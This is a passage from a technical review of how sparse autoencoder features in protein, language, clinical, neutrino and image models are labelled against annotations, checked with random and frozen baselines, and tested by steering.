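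Other studies have extended SAEs to more kinds of protein model. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features from a model with 6 billion parameters. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) examines the part of ESMFold that turns the language model's activations into a structure, and labels 5,595 features for single amino acids and 2,972 for pairs. The number of labelled features doesn't measure how much of a concept list they cover.

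### Putting the annotations into the training

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, call the two ways of labelling features "relevance-based" and "probing-based". Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained linear probes on SAE features to find those that predict properties such as a protein's stability at high temperature. Where a predictive feature had no known function, they treated it as a possible clue to an unknown mechanism.

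Liu, Lei and colleagues argue that either method struggles when one feature mixes several concepts. Their alternative is to reserve some features for chosen concepts before training begins. A linear probe learns to predict each concept from the annotations, and the reserved feature takes its encoder direction from the probe:

$$e_i = e^{r_i}\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the probe's weight vector for concept $i$, and $r_i$ is a learned number that sets the feature's scale. The reconstruction loss can change the scale but not the direction. On its own, the SAE tended to reconstruct activations with its ordinary features and made little use of the reserved ones. So whenever the probe gives a concept a probability above 0.5, the method raises that concept's reserved feature to at least the average strength of the ordinary features. It also adds a loss for known relations between concepts, such as one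 being a subclass of another.

Training some features to match the annotations removes the need to search for matching features, and leaves the others free to represent other things. But a good match then doesn't show that the model's activations separate according to the annotated concepts without supervision, because the training imposed the match. Gaps in the annotations can also affect the direction of a feature trained this way, whereas in an ordinary SAE they affect only the feature's score.

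### Clinical attributes

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested a general-purpose SAE on medical text. The SAE has 65,536 features and was built for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. The expert labels came from Chia, a collection of 1,000 clinical trials in which annotators marked attributes such as pregnancy, allergy or alcohol abuse in the eligibility rules. For each of 167 attributes, Shen chose the best feature on half of the trials and scored it on the other half, using the feature's maximum activation over the text. For comparison, Shen also tested the model's 4,096 neurons and a random dictionary, which is a set of 65,536 random directions.

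| | Mean F1 | Attributes above 0.5 | Attributes above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.399 | 58 | 28 |
| Random dictionary | 0.221 | 19 | 4 |
| Neurons | 0.137 | 5 | 0 |

The random dictionary is the more informative comparison because it offers as many candidates as the SAE. Its 19 successes came from a large choice of directions, without any training. The SAE's advantage grows from about three to one at the usual cut-off of 0.5 to seven to one at 0.7, so the lower cut-off understates the difference.

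Even so, 109 of the 167 attributes had no SAE feature above 0.5. The model may not represent those attributes, it may spread them over several features, or the annotations may be inconsistent. Linear probes for each attribute would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include any.

### Using a probe to choose which features to name

Shen mainly aimed to predict a trial's outcome, such as whether it would finish or stop early, from concepts that a person could check. Shen used the Chia attributes only to test the features. To produce the concepts, one language model proposed two names for each feature, and another tested the names on twelve new passages, much as in the standard method described earlier. Shen kept the better name if its Matthews correlation was at least 0.7. Of 11,082 features, 1,772 passed, and 1,600 of those concerned clinical content. Shen then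 trained an L1 probe to predict the outcome based on which of these concepts were present in a trial's description.

For predicting early termination, the L1 penalty left 162 concepts with non-zero weights. Each concept multiplies the odds of termination by a fixed factor, such as 0.65 for a mention of specific drug names. The probe selects features for their association with an outcome, and their names come from a separate test. This is close to the use of SAEs for discovery that Peng and colleagues recommend.

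To check whether an SAE was necessary, Shen fitted similar probes to the neurons and the random dictionary. A language model then wrote a new name for every feature the probes had selected, and Shen tested these names on fresh text. In the standard test, the active passages were those that activated the feature most. A harder test also included passages that activated it weakly.

| Features selected for trial completion | Names passing the standard test | Names passing the harder test |
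|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random dictionary | 20% | 4% |

This comparison favours the SAE, because its probe could choose only from features that had already passed one naming test, while the other two had no such filter. Even, so, 46 per cent is low for features that had passed before. The first test was lenient, since 1,004 of the 1,772 names that passed did so despite two errors of the same kind on the twelve passages. The large drop in the harder test suggests that many names describe when a feature fires strongly but not when it fires weakly.

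A worked example in the paper shows how this can mislead. The feature named "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" was most active on a line about limited legal capacity in the description of a rectal cancer trial. The explanation quotes the line, so a reader can notice the mismatch, but the probe still counted the concept as present.

The information about trial outcomes was mostly spread across many SAE features. A probe that predicted trial completion from the strengths of many SAE features had a balanced accuracy of 69.3 per cent, where 50 is chance. A probe on the model's raw activations scored 70.4, a difference that could be noise. A probe that used only the presence of verified concepts scored 64.8. The probe on feature strengths was more accurate than this but hard to explain, because its five largest contributions made up only 2 to 3 per cent of a prediction.

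### A neutrino model with information but no matching feature

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a sharper contrast between probes and single features. Their model estimates the direction a neutrino came from, and its angular error is the angle between that estimate and the true direction. The data are simulated, so the true direction is known exactly. The other labels come from the detector's measurements, not human annotators. A linear probe on the model's final activations predicted the angular error with an AUROC of 0.925, but none of the SAE's 1,024 features passed validation for it.

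To pass validation, a feature normally needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery data. It also had to keep distinguishing the classes after the researchers matched events on properties such as brightness, number of pulses and direction, and then do so again on new events. The probe's score of 0.925 was calculated without this matching, so it could partly reflect brightness or another property that makes an event easier to reconstruct. The gap between the probe and the features may therefore be smaller than it looks.

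Information loss in the SAE is an unlikely cause, because the SAE reconstructed 99.4 per cent of the variance in the activations. The researchers also measured how many features a probe needs to predict several properties of an event's shape. The scores in the table are the share of variance explained on new events.

| Property | Probe on activations | Probe on all features | Best single feature | Features needed for 90% of the all-feature score |
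|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of the signal | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three properties, the features together contain as much linearly readable information as the activations, but no single feature contains much of it. The numbers in the last column are upper limits, because the selection method added features one at a time and might have missed a smaller set. Relevance-based labelling would find little here because the SAE spreads each property over many features, not because the model ignores it.

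A concept can also lack a clear feature in one layer but have one in another. In the final layer, the best feature for an event's depth in the ice had an AUROC of 0.60 and failed validation. In the second layer, a feature of a separate SAE had an AUROC of 0.986, and 0.984 after matching. Shen's study and many others search only one layer, so some concepts they fail to match may have good features in other layers.

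Labels also don't always carry over when researchers retrain an SAE. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four SAEs on the same final-layer activations, starting from different random values. All four had a feature similar to number 640, the one for bright, clean events, and in three of them it passed every check. The feature for events dominated by noise-prone readings passed only in the original SAE, and one of the other three had no clear equivalent. In all four SAEs, though, more than 100 features became steadily more active as events became cleaner, and more than 100 others became steadily less active.

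## Controls with random and untrained components

A feature can match a concept without having learned it. The match may be due to chance, which is likely when thousands of features are tested on a few examples, or the feature may respond to something so simple in the input that a random direction would pick it up too. Researchers check for both by replacing a learned component with random numbers and scoring the result the same way.

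### How high luck alone can score

Suppose a dataset has 100 examples, 5 of them positive, and an SAE has 16,384 features that each fire on 5 examples at random. The chance that a given feature hits exactly $h$ positives is

$$P(h) = \frac{\binom{5}{h}\binom{95}{5-h}}{\binom{100}{5}}$$

With five firings and five positives, F1 is simply $h/5$.

| Hits | F1 | Chance for one feature | Expected number among 16,384 |
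|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 in 54 | 301 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.1 |

About ten features would pass the usual F1 cut-off of 0.5, although none is related to the concept. On 100 new examples, each would fire on 0.25 positives on average, so its expected F1 would fall to 0.05.

Scoring on held-out data therefore removes nearly all of these matches. With 400 such concepts, a researcher would find about 3,900 chance matches on the first set. If a match must also have an F1 above 0.5 on a second set, as Simon and Zou required, about two would remain.

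Using more positives also lowers the scores that features can reach by chance. With 1,000 examples, 50 positives and 50 random firings per feature, the best of the 16,384 features would fire on about 10 positives, for an F1 of 0.2, and a score of 0.5 would practically never occur. The minimum of 50 positives that some studies use is therefore enough to rule out high scores by chance, at least for an SAE of this size.

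Searching over thresholds lets more features pass by chance. Suppose each feature ranks the 100 examples in random order, and the researcher can choose how many of the top ones to count as firings. About 51 features now pass 0.5, five times as many as before. Most of the extra ones pass because their two strongest activations happen to fall on positives, which is enough for an F1 of 0.57.

Researchers can also measure the chance level by repeating the search with meaningless labels. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for single entries of a language model's activation whose sign, positive or negative, separates the words for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. A single entry unrelated to the concept scores 0.5. But when they drew 50 words at random and took the best of 2,560 entries, the score reached about 0.65 in the top 5 per cent of draws.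 Real concepts averaged 0.87, which is well above chance, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

Held-out data can't remove every accidental match. The calculation assumes that a feature fires independently of the input, but a random direction in a model's activation space responds to the input. If it happens to give higher values on French text, it will do so on new French text too. Such matches can produce much higher scores than independent firing would.

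### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an SAE has to be learned. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 features, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns as usual.
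- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.

The third version came from observing an SAE during ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the steps, it already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

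They then ran the sparse-probing test from *SAEBench*, whose tasks include recognising a text's language, its topic or a person's profession. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. With a probe on one feature and an L0 of 225, the frozen-decoder SAE scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, and the frozen-encoder SAE scored 0.65.

Those figures come from single runs. At an L0 of 160, the researchers repeated the test with three random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy for BatchTopK SAEs.

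| | Gemma layer 12, one feature | Gemma layer 12, five | Gemma layer 19, one | Gemma layer 19, five | Llama layer 16, one | Llama layer 16, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

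The random directions must be capturing real properties of the text, because chance variation in the sample can't explain these results. With 4,000 training examples and balanced classes, the best of 73,728 unrelated features would score only about 0.53 on the training set and 0.50 on the test set.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good probing score isn't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They suggest that the size of the SAE alone can inflate the score, since some of its many features will correlate with any broad concept. Their conclusion is sound, but it is too strong to say that their baselines "match" the fully trained SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 one-feature comparisons, and three seeds are too few to show that the other nine were ties.

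The frozen baselines also scored lower on the usual test of machine-written descriptions. Trained BatchTopK SAEs averaged 0.90, and soft-frozen ones averaged 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7.

### Objections to the frozen baselines

An SAE might represent concepts with groups of features, in which case testing single features would underestimate how well it does so. Korznikov and colleagues raise this objection, but reply that researchers label and steer single features, so each one needs to be meaningful on its own. They also report that with five features, the best frozen version still came within 3 to 8 per cent of the trained SAE's accuracy.

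Learned features seem to combine better than random ones, which weakens the second reply. In every column pair of the table, the gap between the trained SAE and each frozen version is wider with five features than with one. With five features at layer 19 of Gemma, the error rate is 10 per cent for the trained SAE and 17 per cent for the best frozen version.

Which part is frozen also matters, because a feature's label depends on when it fires, and the encoder determines that. An SAE with a frozen decoder still learns its encoder from 500 million tokens, so its features may well detect concepts. It tests whether the decoder directions matter for probing, and apparently they matter little. The frozen encoder is the better control for labelling, and it did worst at layer 12. Its score of 0.64 there is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report in *SAEBench* for probes on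 the activation's own entries, without an SAE.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any of the random starting directions. But a feature doesn't need to reach the concept's direction to be useful. Let $u$ be a feature's starting direction and $f$ a concept's direction perpendicular to it. The feature can move to

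$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,f$$

which keeps its similarity with $u$ at 0.8 and has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restriction therefore leaves plenty of room to learn.

Requiring features to stay closer to their starting directions is a fairer test. When the minimum similarity rose from 0.8 to 0.95, one-feature accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. Even at 0.95, though, a feature can reach a similarity of 0.31 with any concept, and its encoder direction is unconstrained.

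The benchmark may also be too insensitive to separate good SAEs from bad ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse-probing scores fell within a narrow range across SAE designs, sizes and sparsities. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), audited the *SAEBench* measures and found that two shouldn't be used at all. The others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE, and distinguished less well between SAEs, than researchers had assumed. If a test barely distinguishes between trained SAEs, similar scores for a trained and a frozen SAE are weak evidence that the two are equally good. They are equally a reason not to use the test as evidence that the trained SAE is good, which is the point Korznikov and colleagues set out to make. They call their results a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

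They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with several seeds, and comparing the new SAE with the frozen versions on each measure separately.

### A dictionary that needs no training

Nalagatla and colleagues built features without training an SAE. They used Gemma 3 4B's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. Each token has a row of numbers in this matrix. Starting from one token, they found others whose rows have a similar pattern of positive and negative signs, sorted them into clusters, and recorded the entries whose signs match within each cluster. Each feature is a list of these entries and their expected signs. Its strength on an activation is the share of the listed entries that have the expected sign in that activation.

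They merged the clusters into 16,000 features and compared them with public SAEs of 16,384 features on four of the *SAEBench* datasets, using three seeds. At layer 19, the best single feature had an accuracy of 0.795, compared with 0.797 for the SAE. The table shows the sign dictionary's accuracy minus the SAE's at four layers.

| | One feature | Five features | Fifty features |
|---|---|---|---|
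| Layer 5 | −0.032 | −0.069 | −0.032 |
| Layer 19 | −0.002 | −0.024 | −0.001 |
| Layer 25 | −0.054 | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Layer 32 | −0.073 | −0.026 | +0.003 |

The sign dictionary compares best with the SAE at layer 19, partly because the SAE did poorly there. At layer 25, the best single SAE feature scored 0.891 and the best sign feature 0.837. The one-feature result also depends on how the researchers compute each entry's average, which they subtract before taking signs. On two of the datasets, computing it from running text instead of single tokens shrank the gap at layer 25 from 0.059 to 0.018.

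This dictionary is untrained but not random, because the signs come from the weights of a trained model. The researchers used the same sign method to look for 175 concepts in three models with random weights. They found none in two of the models and 11 in the third, but nearly all in trained models. The comparison therefore shows that training an SAE adds little on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the model's own training is unnecessary.

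It also shows why a high probing score isn't enough to label a feature. Nalagatla and colleagues point out that their features detect kinds of token, not article topics such as sports. A feature that responds to a cluster of sporting words could still classify sports articles well, and a researcher who relied on the probing score alone would give it too broad a label.

### A model that has learned nothing

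Another control trains the SAE as usual, but on a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that these SAEs often get reconstruction and description scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. Karvonen and colleagues ran the comparison on their own benchmark in response to an earlier version of this work. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with the model's final weights and once with the random weights it had before training.

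The SAEs on the trained model did much better at sparse probing than those on the random model, but their advantage was slight for the descriptions. In sparse probing, the random model's SAEs did about as well as probes on the activation's own entries, or worse, so they hadn't isolated anything useful.

Ordinary linear probes on the whole activation reached 94 per cent accuracy in the trained model and 84 per cent in the random one. A random network still gives different activations to different words, and many of these tasks can be solved from vocabulary. A probe with 84 per cent accuracy on such a task may therefore use nothing the model has learned.

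In a summary of the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of their measures were designed to compare SAEs on the same model. For instance, a given change in a probe's accuracy means something different when the probe starts at 84 per cent instead of 94. Sparse-probing accuracy is easier to compare across models, as long as the accuracy of a probe on the whole activation is also reported for each one.

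### Subtracting the random score

In a stricter test of F1 matching, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs on image models with an untrained SAE, whose weights are all random, and with random activations. F1 scores were clearly lower in both random conditions, on bird attributes and on everyday objects, for single features and for groups of up to three. Two existing measures of whether each feature stands for a single concept were less reliable. One barely changed on either dataset, and the other did not separate the conditions on the birds. A third measure, of how well the SAE preserves which images are close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

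The untrained SAE didn't score zero, and its score rose steadily as the number of features grew from 128 to 4,096, because a larger SAE has more chances to match each concept. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE with the same number of features, matched by the same procedure:

$$\Delta = F_1^{\text{trained}} - F_1^{\text{untrained}}$$

both averaged over all concepts. After this correction, bigger was no longer always better. On bird attributes, with activations from the image model CLIP, the score peaked at 512 features for BatchTopK SAEs and 256 for Matryoshka SAEs. The correction also exposed failures. One design trained on the everyday objects, with activations from another image model, scored close to zero with 128 and 256 features, so its matches were no better than random ones.

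Differences from the random score can be hard to compare, because a high random score leaves less room for improvement. If one SAE scores 0.50 against a random 0.10, and another scores 0.70 against a random 0.40, the differences are 0.40 and 0.30. The first difference is larger, but it is 44 per cent of the possible improvement, while the second is 50 per cent. Reporting both scores next to the difference avoids the ambiguity.

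An average also can't show whether a particular label is due to chance. To test that, a researcher would compare the feature's F1 with the best F1 for the same concept in each of many untrained SAEs. Nalagatla and colleagues made a similar comparison using random sets of words.

### Why the controls seem to disagree

Random parts lowered performance only slightly in the frozen-component study, but a random SAE did clearly worse in the study by Klotz and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from which parts were random. A frozen decoder leaves the learned encoder in place, and the sign dictionary uses a trained model's weights, whereas Klotz and colleagues randomised both the encoder and the decoder. Shen's random dictionary for clinical text, which also had no learned directions, fell far short of the SAE.

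Sparse probing also uses a different measure, reporting accuracy on classes that each make up at least 20 per cent of the examples, whereas many annotated attributes are rarer. Suppose a random feature has a recall of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.12, and a learned one has a recall of 0.46 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. On balanced classes, their accuracies are 0.64 and 0.72, like those of the frozen encoder and the trained SAE at layer 12. For a concept with a prevalence of 5 per cent, their F1 scores are 0.22 and 0.50, a much larger gap. The F1 gap would be smaller if the learned feature's advantage were in recall instead of false alarms.

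The number of features affects the comparison in two ways. Having more candidates raises the random score, and the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested were at least 18 times as large as any in the image study. Giving the probe more features also lets it identify a topic by combining many weak clues. With fifty features, this was enough for the sign dictionary to catch up with the SAE at three of the four layers. A high score from a fifty-feature probe is therefore weak evidence that any one of those features should be labelled with the topic.

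A control is only informative for concepts that it could fail to detect. Random networks and random directions preserve word identity, so they do well on concepts that depend on vocabulary. In Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model, features still matched single amino acids but no longer matched any Swiss-Prot concept. Similarly, in the chess results, features from a random model were almost as good as the trained model's features at detecting that a player still has a queen, but far worse at detecting check.

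But harder concepts don't always widen the gap between trained and random SAEs. Klotz and colleagues found that their corrected scores were higher for everyday objects than for fine details of birds. For one rare attribute, purple underparts, none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed it. If neither SAE detects a concept, both score badly and the gap is small. The gap is widest for concepts that the model has learned to represent and the trained SAE has isolated, but that are hard to detect directly from the words or pixels.

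## Tests that change the feature or the input

Random controls can rule out chance, but they can't show that a feature follows the concept itself. If nearly every photograph of a tennis ball also shows a tennis court, a feature for courts will match the label "ball" however many held-out photographs are tested. To tell a court feature from a ball feature, a researcher has to change the feature or the input and observe the effect.

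### Two places to intervene

Changing the input tests whether the concept makes the feature fire. For a feature labelled "ball", this could mean editing the ball out of a photograph of a court, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the feature stops firing. Researchers can also force the feature to fire while the model answers an unrelated question, then check whether the concept appears in the answer, to test whether the feature makes the model produce it.

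There are two common ways to force a feature to fire. The simpler one adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The other, known as clamping, replaces the feature's strength $z_i$ with a fixed value $\alpha$, rebuilds the activation, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except feature $i$ cancels, which leaves

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\, d_i$$

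The two methods are identical wherever the feature is silent.

Both push the activation along the decoder direction, whereas F1 depends on the encoder direction. The two directions can differ, as they did for the "starts with S" feature under absorption, so a feature can have a good F1 score and steer badly, or the reverse.

### Good detectors that steer badly

AxBench, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, tests steering as well as detection. For each of 500 concepts per layer, a Gemma 2 model answers ten ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it towards the concept. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($s_c$), follows the instruction ($s_i$) and reads as fluent text ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

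$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{s_c} + \frac{1}{s_i} + \frac{1}{s_f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. The researchers tried 14 strengths, used half of the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and reported the score on the other half.

The baselines include prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to mention the concept, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction jointly for detection and steering. The table shows the steering scores alongside the mean detection AUROC.

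| Method | Detection, mean | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 | Steering, mean of four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
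| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst at steering. The earlier example with baseball and formality suggests why. The ideal probe in that example has weights $(1, -1)$, because it subtracts formality to isolate baseball. Adding that vector to an activation raises baseball by 2 but also has the unwanted effect of lowering formality by 1. With thousands of dimensions, a probe may cancel many such properties. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the difference in means, which doesn't subtract anything to improve detection, steers better.

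Wu and colleagues found that choosing SAE features with labelled data greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. They conclude that better classification doesn't directly lead to better steering.

Haque and colleagues reached a similar result with p-IgGen, a small language model that generates antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. They combined the two ways of labelling. First they trained a logistic probe on the SAE's features to identify which J gene segment a heavy chain came from, and shortlisted the 500 features with the largest positive weights. Then they kept the features whose F1 beat the always-yes baseline by the required margin. The probe's own F1 averaged 0.93 over the six genes.

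For the gene IGHJ4, the researchers took the three best features in the last layer, the strongest of which had an F1 of 0.75. They added each feature's decoder direction at a range of strengths and had the model generate 1,000 sequences. For all three features, the share of IGHJ4 sequences changed unpredictably with the strength, when it should have risen if the features controlled the gene. They report the same failure for other genes and in the other three layers, where the best IGHJ4 features had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95.

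They suspect feature splitting. Each feature fires at a single position in the gene, so several may have to act together to change which gene the model generates. There is also little reason to expect that steering a feature would favour one gene over another if it fires on an amino acid that all the genes share.

### Ordered SAEs

The same researchers then tried ordered SAEs, which resemble Matryoshka SAEs but treat every feature as the end of its own group. The first feature alone has to reconstruct the activation, as do the first two together, the first three, and so on, with more weight on the early groups. This pushes general concepts towards the start of the list.

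Haque and colleagues looked for the gene IGHJ4 among the first 50 features. Feature 12 matched it, and the share of IGHJ4 sequences rose steadily as they steered the feature more strongly (correlation 0.94). Steering feature 49, which had a strongly negative probe weight, lowered the share just as steadily (−0.98). In two other antibody models, IgLM and ProGen2-OAS, steering a feature for the gene IGHJ6 gave correlations of 0.87 and 0.99. For p-IgGen, the steered sequences remained plausible antibodies by several measures.

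However, the features became harder to interpret. The standard SAE's features fire at particular positions in the gene, while features 12 and 49 fire all along the sequence, including long before the gene begins. The researchers suggest that these features signal early which gene is coming, which would explain why they can influence it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ordering, because the ordered SAE for p-IgGen also had a quarter as many features as the standard one and trained on 100,000 sequences instead of 1.8 million. The researchers also chose its features partly by their place in the list. p-IgGen is the only model for which they showed that standard features fail. A correlation measures how steadily the share changes, not by how much.

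Adding a fixed vector in a model's last layer favours roughly the same amino acids at every position, because no later layer can process the change. If those amino acids are common in IGHJ4, steering could raise its share even if the feature doesn't represent the gene.

### Features labelled from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen found much better steering with features they had labelled from annotated posts. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with 131,000 features at layers 17 and 32, and eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects from cooking to law. They removed features with too little effect on the model's output, matched the rest to tags by calibrated F1 (described earlier), and kept the 50 best pairs in each forum.

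To steer the model, they clamped each feature at 20 strengths from 100 to 575 and had the model answer 20 AxBench instructions at each one. They chose the strength separately for every pair using three quarters of the answers, and used the rest for scoring. Several forums reached about the same overall score as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but prompting remained clearly better. As a check, they also steered with 100 random features labelled with their machine-written descriptions from Neuronpedia, and these did about as poorly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

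The concept rating alone is a better test of a label than the overall score. Asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model with the "China" feature active recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for following the instruction, so its overall score was 0, although the label was plainly right. With the "alcohol" feature active, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and added a warning to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5. On the concept rating, the gap between feature steering and prompting mostly closed.

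When the filter for influence on the output is removed, the labels depend only on agreement between firing and tags, so nothing selects for features that affect the text. Steering still got only slightly worse, which was the most surprising result. A good match on annotated posts was therefore usually enough to predict what these features would make the model write about.

### What the comparison with LoRA leaves out

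The LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Many of them were long machine-written descriptions, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations", which are harder to work into an answer than a tag such as "dinosaur". When Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting with their tags, its score rose too, and they think the simpler labels may be the reason. LoRA might also have improved, but they didn't rerun it. The concept ratings suggest that simpler labels don't explain all of feature steering's improvement, since it gained on prompting when both used the same tags.

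The two studies also selected features differently. The AxBench concepts came from a random sample of features, whereas the tags went to the 50 best matches in each forum. AxBench therefore measures how well a typical described feature steers, while Jørgensen and Hansen measure how well the most clearly labelled ones do. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested their selected features with the original Neuronpedia descriptions, and these features steered better than random features with Neuronpedia descriptions. Some of the improvement therefore comes from selecting good features rather than labelling them better.

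The newer study lists its use of a separate steering strength for each feature as another difference from AxBench, which it says used one strength throughout. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength for each concept. The newer study did base each choice on more answers, 15 instead of 5, which makes a poor choice less likely. Tuning the strength also gives steering an advantage over prompting, which has no strength to adjust.

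The researchers set the pipeline's main parameters by repeatedly running the steering test and keeping the values that raised the concept rating. They tuned only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums are a fairer test. The method failed on another model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with public SAEs.

The language model that rates the answers can err in the other direction, giving low ratings to answers that contain the concept. With an "ornithology" feature active, the model being tested wrote a biography of Walt Disney as a mousy-looking bird, and the concept rating was 0. With a "Spain" feature active, it wrote a code comment in Spanish, which was also rated 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the language model did, although there was no clear bias towards any method.

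### Selecting features for their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues introduced the filter that made so little difference for Jørgensen and Hansen, and found that it had a large effect. They first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix to find the 20 tokens that the feature most directly promotes. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among these 20.

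The output score needs a single intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and force the feature to a high value. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, then

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\, p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

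A top-ranked token has $r/V$ close to zero, so the score is roughly the probability that the feature gives to its top token.

Feature 9508 in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers set the feature to a moderate value, the model wrote about a teacher. At a high value, it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The label accurately describes the input that activates the feature, but not the text the feature makes the model produce.

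In a sample of 100 random features per layer, keeping only those with an output score above 0.9 roughly doubled how often the promoted tokens appeared in steered text. Removing the same number of features at random made no real difference. This test is partly circular, because the filter and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench is a fairer test, because a language model judges whether the text fits the description. The table shows the overall scores for Gemma 2 9B.

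| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The scores rose before Arad and colleagues applied any filter, so choosing the right features explains only part of the two- to threefold improvement they attribute to it. At layer 31, the unfiltered rerun accounts for three quarters of the gain, which must come from other differences in how the two studies steered. At layer 20, the filter accounts for about 70 per cent of the gain. Filtering also leaves out the concepts whose features fail, while the published scores for LoRA and the other baselines cover all the concepts.

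The table helps reconcile the two studies. Jørgensen and Hansen used a cut-off of 0.001. At that cut-off, Arad and colleagues also found that the filter added only a little, 0.08 at layer 20 and 0.03 at layer 31. Their large gain at layer 20 needed a cut-off a hundred times higher.

### Similarity to a probe's direction

If probes find a concept's direction, features that point the same way might steer towards it. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) examined this with sets of features. They steered layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B on three tasks: writing positive text, avoiding toxic text, and answering from a supplied passage when it contradicts what the model learned in training. They ranked features with four existing rules, such as difference in mean activation or mutual information, and combined the top $k$ into one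 steering vector.

The rankings were a rough guide. As $k$ increased from 100 to 1,500, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell. In another test, the researchers kept the 50 highest-ranked features and drew 50 more at random from the next 100. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the top 100.

They then trained probes on the same activations and measured each feature's cosine similarity to the probe's direction. Similarity fell roughly exponentially with rank, but a few low-ranked features were still very similar to the probe. They conclude that similarity correlates with steering success, and that feature splitting leaves some useful features with low ranks.

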